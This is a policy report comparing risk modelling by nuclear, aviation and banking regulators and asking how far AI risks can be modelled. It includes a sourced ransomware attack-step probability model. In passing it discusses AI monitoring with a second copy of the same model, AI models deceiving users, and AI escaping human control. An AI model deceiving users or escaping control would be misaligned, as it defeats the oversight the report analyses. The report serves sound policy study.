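In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living next to it already face, and no more than 0.1% to the cancer risk of people in the wider area. An average American's risk of accidental death was then about one in 2,000 a year, so the first goal allows a plant to add about one in 2 million. Testing directly whether a plant meets the goals requires a Level 3 PRA, which few plants had. The NRC therefore came to use a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years as a working benchmark. The invented plant above has a frequency of one in 100,000, so it would meet the benchmark easily.

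The NRC's safety goals are a policy statement, and its benchmark of one in 10,000 guides the agency's decisions but is not a general condition of every licence. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of high-risk industries, makes the benchmark sound more binding than it is by describing it as a level that American operators must show they stay below.

The NRC's next policy statement, in August 1995, encouraged its staff to use PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement deterministic analysis and defence in depth. Under guidance that followed in 1998, a plant owner could use a PRA to support a request to change its licence, for example to test a pump less often, if the calculated increase in risk was small. Because a good model could save money, many owners improved theirs without being required to.

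By then the NRC already required PRAs for new designs. From April 1989, anyone who wanted the agency to certify a reactor design in advance had to include a PRA of that design in the application, according to a later NRC document. In 2007 the agency began requiring only a description of the PRA and its results, though applicants still had to do the analysis.

In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked owners of operating plants to search for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents. Owners usually chose probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), though they could use other methods. The NRC's *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information* (2026) confirms that a company applying for a construction permit under Part 50, the older licensing route, still does not need a PRA, a position the commissioners repeated in November 2024. If a company submits one anyway, NRC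 staff may not treat it as the sole basis for their findings.

Part 53, the newest licensing route, took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) recounts that the NRC began exploring rules built around risk in the mid-2000s but made no formal change until Congress ordered one.

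Part 53 requires an applicant to use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination (eCFR, *Analysis requirements*). The applicant uses the analysis to help choose which accidents to study, decide which equipment matters most for safety and judge whether the plant has enough layers of protection. The operator must update the analysis at least every five years until the plant closes.

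The NRC added the alternatives to a PRA late in the rulemaking. *Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, welcomes the move away from a framework based strictly on PRA, because some new technologies lack the data or operating history for a full PRA. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* contains no numerical limit. Applicants can propose their own risk measures and objectives, which must be "acceptable" to the NRC.

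| Route to approval | Risk analysis that the applicant needs | Fixed accident tests |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50, construction permit | None | Yes |
| Part 52, design certification | PRA, with a description and results in the application | Yes |
| Part 53, optional | PRA, other systematic evaluations or both | Yes |

Even Part 53, the rule that relies most on risk analysis, keeps some fixed tests. An applicant must still show, using conservative assumptions, that the plant would reach a safe and stable state in a set of design-basis accidents, counting only on a limited set of equipment and human actions. But the NRC did relax some of the old tests. According to the agency's summary, *Part 53*, applicants no longer have to assume the failure of a single component regardless of its importance to risk, or separately assess an aircraft crash.

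A further proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published in July 2026, would use frequencies to help determine which fixed tests apply. It would sort accidents into design-basis events and rarer ones, largely by how often the initiating event occurs. The rarer events would be treated less conservatively, and applicants could exclude some events altogether as not credible. The NRC chose the frequency of the initiating event, rather than of the whole accident sequence, partly so that applicants would not need a full PRA. Its chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

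### Checking the nuclear models

A task force of regulatory staff reviewed the draft of WASH-1400 and sent Rasmussen its comments in December 1974 (Atomic Energy Commission, *Reactor Safety Study*, 1974). Lewis's group later complained about how the comments were handled. Reviewers have little effect if the modeller can ignore a good objection without giving a reason.

An outside committee reviewed the next large study, a 1989 draft that updated the estimated accident risks for five American plants, and the NRC published the committee's findings. The members came from a university, a national laboratory, the British nuclear authority and the industry's own research institute, among other places. One member was Rasmussen, whose earlier study the new one built on. He brought expertise, but his membership made the committee less independent than its list of institutions suggests.

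Reviewers also needed a technical standard to compare models with, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society wrote one for PRAs. In its guide for newer reactor types, the NRC endorses a consensus standard of this kind and industry guidance on peer review, but lists exceptions where its staff disagree.

In a typical peer review, a team of analysts from other plants and consultancies checks a risk model against each requirement of the standard. The team records its findings, and the model's owner has to resolve them or explain why they don't affect the decision the model is meant to support. NRC staff can then concentrate on the assumptions that matter for that decision. They consider the model alongside other evidence. For new plants, the NRC's review plan (2015) tells them to also examine the applicant's deterministic analysis of severe accidents.

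This division of labour is workable, but reviewers from the same industry tend to use the same data and methods, so they can miss the same risks. People outside the industry often cannot check the details because the NRC withholds many of them on security grounds.

The government is also narrowing one form of independent advice. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel set up by law in 1957, reviews reactor applications and advises the NRC's commissioners. A November 2026 rule would limit it to legally required reviews and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

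### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators decide how rare a failure must be by asking how bad it would be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, use the same scale for the systems of large airliners:

| Severity of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 |
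| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The regulations say only that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The figure of one in a billion comes from official guidance, and EASA's version explains where it came from. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed, and the guidance calls this arbitrary, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

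$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour for each failure}$$

Test flights can't confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion flight hours, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly that many hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result depends heavily on whether those parts fail independently. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, multiplying their failure rates gives a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. That calculation is invalid if the same ice storm can block both sensors, and joint failures can then be much more frequent.

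This is one reason for the single-failure rule. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, so a manufacturer cannot defend a dangerous design by claiming that the critical part almost never breaks. EASA has long had this rule in its certification requirements. The FAA relied on guidance until 2024, when it added the rule to its system-safety regulation.

The calculation mostly excludes human error because, according to the guidance, quantifying the errors of pilots and mechanics is not feasible. Manufacturers instead make assumptions about how crews will respond. A wrong assumption can put a failure in the wrong row of the table, and every later step then uses the wrong target.

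Safety management systems cover the organisations that build, fly and maintain aircraft. ICAO brought earlier requirements for them together in Annex 19 to the international civil aviation convention. An organisation assesses a hazard, decides whether the risk is tolerable, and then monitors whether its controls work. ICAO's manual illustrates this with a grid of words and scores, similar to those the EU Code of Practice accepts for AI. An airline can run a sound safety management system without calculating a frequency.

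### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

That design was possible because Boeing's engineers had rated the severity of an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". They assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor that moved the tail surface. With a "major" rating, the single-failure rule for catastrophes did not apply, and Boeing did not carry out the more detailed failure analysis that a worse rating would have called for.

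The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would set MCAS off. In the accidents, the same failure also shook the control column and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to diagnose several apparent problems at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

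The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had described the result as catastrophic. Later in development, Boeing increased the distance that MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not properly account for this change or for repeated activations in its risk assessment.

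An independent regulator might have caught the mistake, but the FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. The FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to this unit by late 2016. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Boeing had not updated some of the documents that would have shown the FAA how much the software had changed.

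The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness as well as the FAA's oversight. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA can, but here the people who could see the weak assumption worked for the company that would have to pay to correct it.

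The FAA also had its own risk model. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. Officials still allowed flights to continue while Boeing rewrote the software. They again expected pilots to cope, and decided that a warning to them would keep the risk acceptable. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

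Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Its MCAS flight-control software now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress changed the certification process but kept the delegation scheme. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must also review the assumptions about human behaviour, which are the ones most likely to be wrong. In 2024, as Congress had instructed, the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems to aircraft manufacturers.

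### How much of the safety came from the models?

Touzet and colleagues say risk modelling partly explains the better safety of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That is a fair claim, but it is hard to say how much modelling contributed, because regulators introduced it over the same decades as redundant equipment, better training and incident reporting. There is no comparable industry that lacked one of these measures to use as a comparison.

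By the FAA's count, the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA did not require airlines to have full safety management systems until 2018, which suggests that formal risk management by airlines played a limited role in that fall. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators had worked together to study past accidents and agree on remedies, such as better training and systems that warn pilots of high ground. They used modelling to estimate how much risk each remedy would remove, which helped them choose among remedies, but most of their knowledge came from accidents.

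The one-in-a-billion rule could address only part of the problem, because in EASA's derivation, failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of serious accidents. The rule probably encouraged manufacturers to install redundant systems, and it is hard to tell how much of any safety gain came from the calculation and how much from the spare equipment.

Nuclear power offers clearer examples of risk models being useful. The NRC says that studies of plant risk and operating experience led it to look beyond its original list of design-basis accidents. It then wrote new rules for complete losses of alternating-current power and for reactors that fail to shut down when they should. Regulators learned about these dangers partly from risk analysis and dealt with them through fixed requirements. But after Three Mile Island the industry also rebuilt its operator training and set up an institute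 to share lessons from incidents, and those reforms could account for much of the later improvement in safety.

### Lessons for AI

AI developers can draw event trees and fault trees and look for common causes of failure, because these methods don't depend on reactor physics. Suppose a company uses one AI model to do a task and a second copy of the same model to check it. If each copy misses a dangerous error 2% of the time, the company might claim that both will miss it in only 0.04% of cases. But the copies have even more in common than the two diesel generators. They have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so the true figure could be close to 2%.

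Developers could also copy the practice of testing how people respond under realistic conditions. An AI safety plan may depend on an employee noticing a warning and stopping a model in time. The 737 MAX crashes would give a regulator good reason to ask whether the developer had tested that employee with several alarms going off at once, and whether anyone outside the company had checked the result.

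The numbers are much harder to transfer to AI. Engineers know the physics of a reactor well enough to calculate how fast a core heats up without cooling, and they have long records of how often pumps and generators fail. AI developers have no comparable blueprint of how their models work, which makes the models' behaviour less predictable, as Touzet and colleagues note. There is no equivalent of the 2% for a generator for how often a new model will deceive its users. Even nuclear regulators now accept alternatives to a PRA, which are especially useful for reactor designs with little operating history.

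Designs also change much faster in AI. A reactor may run for decades with modest changes, so it is reasonable to require an update to its risk model at least every five years. A frontier developer may replace its leading AI model several times in one year, and operating data from the old model may be of little use in estimating the new one's risks.

Deliberate misuse may be the largest difference. WASH-1400 left out sabotage, and American regulators still deal with attacks on reactors mainly through a fixed test. They define a group of attackers with certain skills and weapons, and the plant has to show that it can defend itself against them. The regulators do not calculate how often such an attack would happen. Many of the gravest AI scenarios involve criminals or terrorists, and for those the closest nuclear precedent is this fixed test.

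## What happened when banks were allowed to model their own risks?

Once banks could set their own capital requirements with approved risk models, many reported less risk than they had, especially when short of capital. Banking is a harder test of self-modelling than nuclear power or aviation, because a bank's risk estimate directly sets a cost the bank must bear. It is also easier to study, because loans default and trades lose money often enough for researchers to compare the estimates with the results.

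### The bargain

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks generally want to hold less of it than supervisors would like. Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, supervisors sorted assets into broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A loan to a shaky company needed as much capital as a loan to a solid one but earned more interest, so the rule rewarded banks for taking risk.

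The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes how supervisors agreed to let banks use their own models for trading risks, as the industry had asked, if they met standards for risk management and used certain common settings. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, extended the idea to loans. A bank could now estimate each borrower's probability of default, and it had to hold more capital when that estimate was higher.

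Supervisors had to approve the models first. German banks had to show that they had already used a model internally for at least three years, and then had to validate it every year. This was a lot of work for both banks and supervisors, because many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99% is $10 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those bad days. For a loss *L* that varies continuously,

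$$P(L > \text{VaR}_{99\%}) = 0.01, \qquad \text{ES}_{99\%} = E[\,L \mid L > \text{VaR}_{99\%}\,]$$

Value-at-risk leaves out how bad the worst days are, which is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent disasters. Suppose two banks each lose more than $10 million on ten days out of 1,000. The first loses $12 million on each of the ten. The second loses $12 million on nine of them and $500 million on the tenth. Both have a value-at-risk of about $10 million, but their expected shortfall, the average loss on those ten days, is $12 million for the first and $60.8 million for the second. The Basel rules now base trading capital on expected shortfall, though they still use value-at-risk to check the models.

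Under the 1996 rules, a bank scaled its value-at-risk up to a ten-day period and held capital of at least three times the recent average. A bank whose one-day value-at-risk averaged $10 million could multiply by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure of about $31.6 million, and would then need at least about $95 million of capital.

Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* reports the argument that a bank that could show its model was accurate should have a multiplier of one. The Basel Committee replied that markets produce more extreme moves than the usual statistical assumptions allow, that volatility can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. So the multiplier was partly a crude allowance for risks the models left out.

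### How supervisors check a trading model

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) describes the check. The bank compares each day's result with the value-at-risk it had calculated for that day, and counts an "exception" whenever the loss was larger. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate 99% model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

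$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{250-k}$$

The multiplier rises with the count. The version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* in force since 2023 keeps the same boundaries but lowers the multipliers and now applies them to expected shortfall.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
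| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | Less than 0.1% |

Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase only by showing that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic. The current rules also test each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level has to switch from its own model to the supervisor's standard formula.

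The test catches very bad models but often misses slightly optimistic ones. A model that covers only 98% of days will produce twice as many exceptions as it should, but it will land in the green zone about 44% of the time, according to the Basel Committee's figures. If losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports a risk figure about 12% too low will have this 98% coverage.

The profit data used to test a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. Fee income is fairly steady and has little to do with market risk, so a bank that counts it as trading profit will record fewer exceptions. The Committee warned about this in 1996, but Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees, commissions or intraday trading, and that this could lead supervisors to accept a faulty model.

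### Events too rare to count

Backtesting works because a trading model makes a new forecast every day and should be wrong two or three times a year. No such check exists for an event that should happen once in thousands of years. Basel's formula for loans already has this problem. It is based on a level of loss that a bank should exceed in only one year out of 1,000, so a supervisor would have to wait 2,500 years to expect two or three larger losses. Supervisors can compare predicted default rates with actual defaults, but they cannot check the estimate of the extreme loss that the capital is meant to cover.

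Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are even harder to check against outcomes. Suppose a developer claims that its model will cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 years. If the claim is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9%. If the true rate is once in 100 years, the chance is still about 90%. A regulator would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe.

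The more frequent steps in a scenario are easier to check. In the invented example of AI-assisted break-ins, 15 intrusions in one year would cast doubt on a developer's prediction of five a year. But if its estimate that 2% of intrusions lead to a $1 billion loss were badly wrong, it could take decades to see enough cases to tell.

### What banks reported about their loans

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), which uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied to use their own models, but these were mostly large banks and made about half of the loans.

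Those 45 banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each set of models. For several years, each bank therefore estimated the chance of default for all these loans, but its estimates determined its capital for only some of them. Two banks might have lent to the same company and both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one bank's estimate affected its capital.

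For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not, which reduced capital requirements by 12.5 to 17.5%. The estimates that affected capital also understated actual defaults, a bias the others did not show. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

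Surprise at the financial crisis is unlikely to explain the gap, because it should have affected both groups of estimates for the same company. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the low estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. And the gap was widest where banks had the most to gain from a low estimate, such as when they had little capital to spare.

This need not be fraud, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright manipulation. Banks did not noticeably cut their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. The problem was greatest among loans made after the reform. One possible reason is that loan officers had less incentive to record bad news that was hard to quantify, such as doubts about a company's managers. The models would then have lacked information the bank had, even if nobody changed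 the formula.

*Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, by Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together. It found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. The effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where an outsider would have the most trouble disputing the figure. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, estimated the difference in average default probability at up to one percentage point across a bank's portfolio. Comparing banks with each other cannot establish which is right about any one borrower, but if they were disagreeing honestly, their estimates would not normally depend on how much they needed capital.

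### What they reported about their trading

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted backtesting exceptions at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their 497 observations each cover one bank for one quarter. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks' average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The models were therefore far too cautious before the crisis and far too optimistic during it.

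Market turmoil explains part of that jump. To separate its effect from that of the banks' incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another in the same quarter and each bank with its own usual record. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Greater risk-taking does not account for this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100.

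A harder objection is that the banks hit worst by the crisis may simply have had the worst models. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces much of that, so it has less reason to avoid another. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Model quality seems unlikely to drop so sharply between four exceptions and five, although with only 16 banks, a few bad cases could strongly influence the result.

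They also found that the link between low capital and under-reporting was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. That is when supervisors most need to know which banks are in trouble.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives that its chief investment office held in London. The positions were so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, the man behind them, the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its inquiry in March 2013.

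In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit. At the end of that month the bank introduced a new model, which cut the portfolio's measured risk by about half. The office was back under its limit without having sold anything, and it then added to its positions. The bank withdrew the model in May after finding that it depended on manual data entry and contained errors.

JPMorgan's own review described one of the errors. A spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. This made the changes look half as large as they were.

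The people who wanted the new model needed a lower figure, and the bank's internal reviewers approved the model while the office was under pressure to get back below its limit. The error may have been honest, but the bank would probably have looked much more closely at a mistake that doubled the measured risk.

### How supervisors responded

Supervisors mostly kept the models but limited what a bank could gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total used to set its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030. American agencies were still revising their rules in 2026 and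 proposed changes for banks of all sizes in March, according to Columbia Law School's blog on corporations and capital markets.

The floor prevents only extreme understatement. If a bank's honest estimate would be €90 billion, it could understate that by 15% and report €76.5 billion, which is still above the floor. The floor can also penalise a bank whose assets are very safe. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in a review of the research, favour simpler measures such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however risky they are. The bank then has no estimate to understate, but it is again rewarded for choosing riskier assets.

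The Basel Committee withdrew internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and similar events. A few rare, enormous losses account for most of the total, so banks had little data on the cases that mattered, and their methods varied so much that supervisors could not compare the results. Banks now use a standard formula based mainly on their income, and national supervisors can choose whether past losses count as well. Of the risks that banks used to model to set their capital requirements, operational risk is the most like catastrophic AI risk.

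Stress tests take the choice of scenario away from the bank. The Federal Reserve describes a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and uses its own models to estimate what each large American bank would lose. The results affect how much capital the bank needs. In the EU, banks run the common scenario through their own models and supervisors challenge the results, which leaves the banks more room to make optimistic estimates.

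A supervisor's models can also be wrong, and then the error affects every bank at once. The Cato Institute's *More Proof Math Gone Mad* warns of this danger, citing the economist Kevin Dowd's criticism of the Federal Reserve's models. The choice of scenario matters just as much. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's severe scenario kept short-term interest rates near zero. Rates instead rose steeply, and the resulting losses on bonds helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank was not yet part of the test, but a test that assumed low rates would have been poorly suited to finding its main weakness.

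The last response was to have someone challenge the models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", or criticism by people who understand the model, have no stake in its result and have the authority to get it changed. Banks were to examine a model's theory and assumptions, monitor how it performed in use, and compare its predictions with outcomes.

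US agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the old guidance, including validation and monitoring, but states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers will have to work out much of this for themselves.

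### The case for internal models

Supervisors turned to models because fixed capital charges have drawbacks. If every company loan needs the same capital, a bank has a reason to drop its safest customers. A bank also knows far more about its borrowers and trades than a supervisor could put into a standard formula.

The reform did some of what its designers wanted. The German banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and the increase was greatest for companies that the models rated as safe. But Behn and colleagues found that the models underestimated defaults most severely for these companies, so lending shifted towards safe companies less than the ratings suggested. The study did not weigh the benefits of the extra lending against the loss of capital.

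Modelling may also have improved how banks manage risk. To use its own models, a bank had to collect data on past losses, measure its risks regularly and use the results in its own decisions. The under-reporting studies don't measure this benefit, which could be large. The German evidence also offers some support for the models themselves, since banks' estimates were less biased when capital requirements did not depend on them.

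### What this means for AI developers

An AI developer would face a similar temptation if a regulator made release depend on the developer's own risk estimate. In the invented example, the estimate of 0.3 losses a year is above the threshold of 0.2. The developer could spend months improving its safeguards, or it could lower its estimate of the share of intrusions that would cause a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1.3%, which would bring the result down to 0.195. Both percentages might be defensible, and several years of data would probably not settle which was more accurate.

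The equivalent of an output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards for every AI model above a certain level of capability, however low the developer estimated its risk to be. The developer could still use its risk model to show that it needed more safeguards, or to choose where to focus its effort, but not to justify going below the minimum. As with banks, some developers would have to take precautions they did not need.

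A regulator could also set common scenarios. It might tell every developer to assume the same criminal group, the same 50 attempts a year and the same 2% chance of a large loss. Each developer would then estimate only how much its own model helps the attackers. This would leave developers fewer numbers to adjust in their own favour and make their results easier to compare. Someone would still have to look for dangers outside the set scenarios, since a developer that prepares only for the official ones could miss a risk equivalent to rising interest rates for banks.

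Outside challenge matters most for estimates that no one can backtest. In Germany, supervisors had to approve banks' models before the banks could use them, but this did not prevent the problem. A challenger needs the developer's data and an independent estimate to compare with the developer's own. If several developers and some outsiders estimated the same scenario, the regulator could check whether the lowest estimates came from the developers that most needed them to be low, as Plosser and Santos found among banks.

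## Can the risks of advanced AI be modelled well enough to base rules on?

Only some risks of advanced AI can be modelled well enough to base rules on, and even those only partly. Researchers have built models of AI-assisted cybercrime that start from real data and show which steps of an attack AI makes easier, but the totals can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on who supplies the estimates. Such models are good enough for deciding which danger to work on first, but seldom for deciding whether a risk is above or below a threshold. For loss of control, where an AI system comes to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it, there is even less evidence to base a model on.

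### A ransomware model, step by step

Most published models of AI misuse have the same core. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) writes the extra harm that AI causes along one route as

$$\Delta E[H] = (N_{AI} \times P_{AI} \times h_{AI}) - (N_0 \times P_0 \times h_0)$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The second bracket is the baseline, meaning the harm that attackers would do without AI.

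*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The largest group of its 20 authors is from SaferAI, and the others are from organisations such as RAND, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute. In one model, a gang of about ten professional criminals with around $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

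The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated how often each step succeeds without AI if the previous one succeeded. The figures come from industry surveys, security companies and government agencies, and an outside expert reviewed them. The low and high values are meant to leave a 5% chance that the true figure is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

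| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the web application | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep a channel open to the gang | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
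| Encrypt the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the nine middle values gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. The team assumed ten such gangs, each making 200 attacks a year, and put the cost of a successful attack at about $0.8 million. The baseline is then

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

Murray and colleagues checked this against what is known about criminals' incomes. Their figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If every ransomware criminal earned about that much, the worldwide total would be around $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis counted for 2024. So the ransom estimate is at least plausible. But ransoms make up only about a fifth of the $0.8 million, and the check doesn't cover the rest,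 which is the victims' cost of recovery.

The team then estimated what AI changes. It used two sets of test tasks for AI models: Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it invited agreed to take part. They imagined that the attackers had an AI capable of solving a given task, then estimated the number of gangs, the number of attacks, the damage and the chance of success at the steps where AI might matter. There were ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert gave 50 best guesses, with a range and a reason for each. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

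The team combined the experts' answers in a computer simulation. For each expert and each factor, they fitted a probability curve to the best guess and the range. In each run, the simulation picked an expert at random, drew one value from each of that expert's curves and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible losses. Using one expert per run matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too.

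### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues had human estimates only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which has both sets of estimates, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The humans' overall estimate of how much AI increases the risk was in places more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

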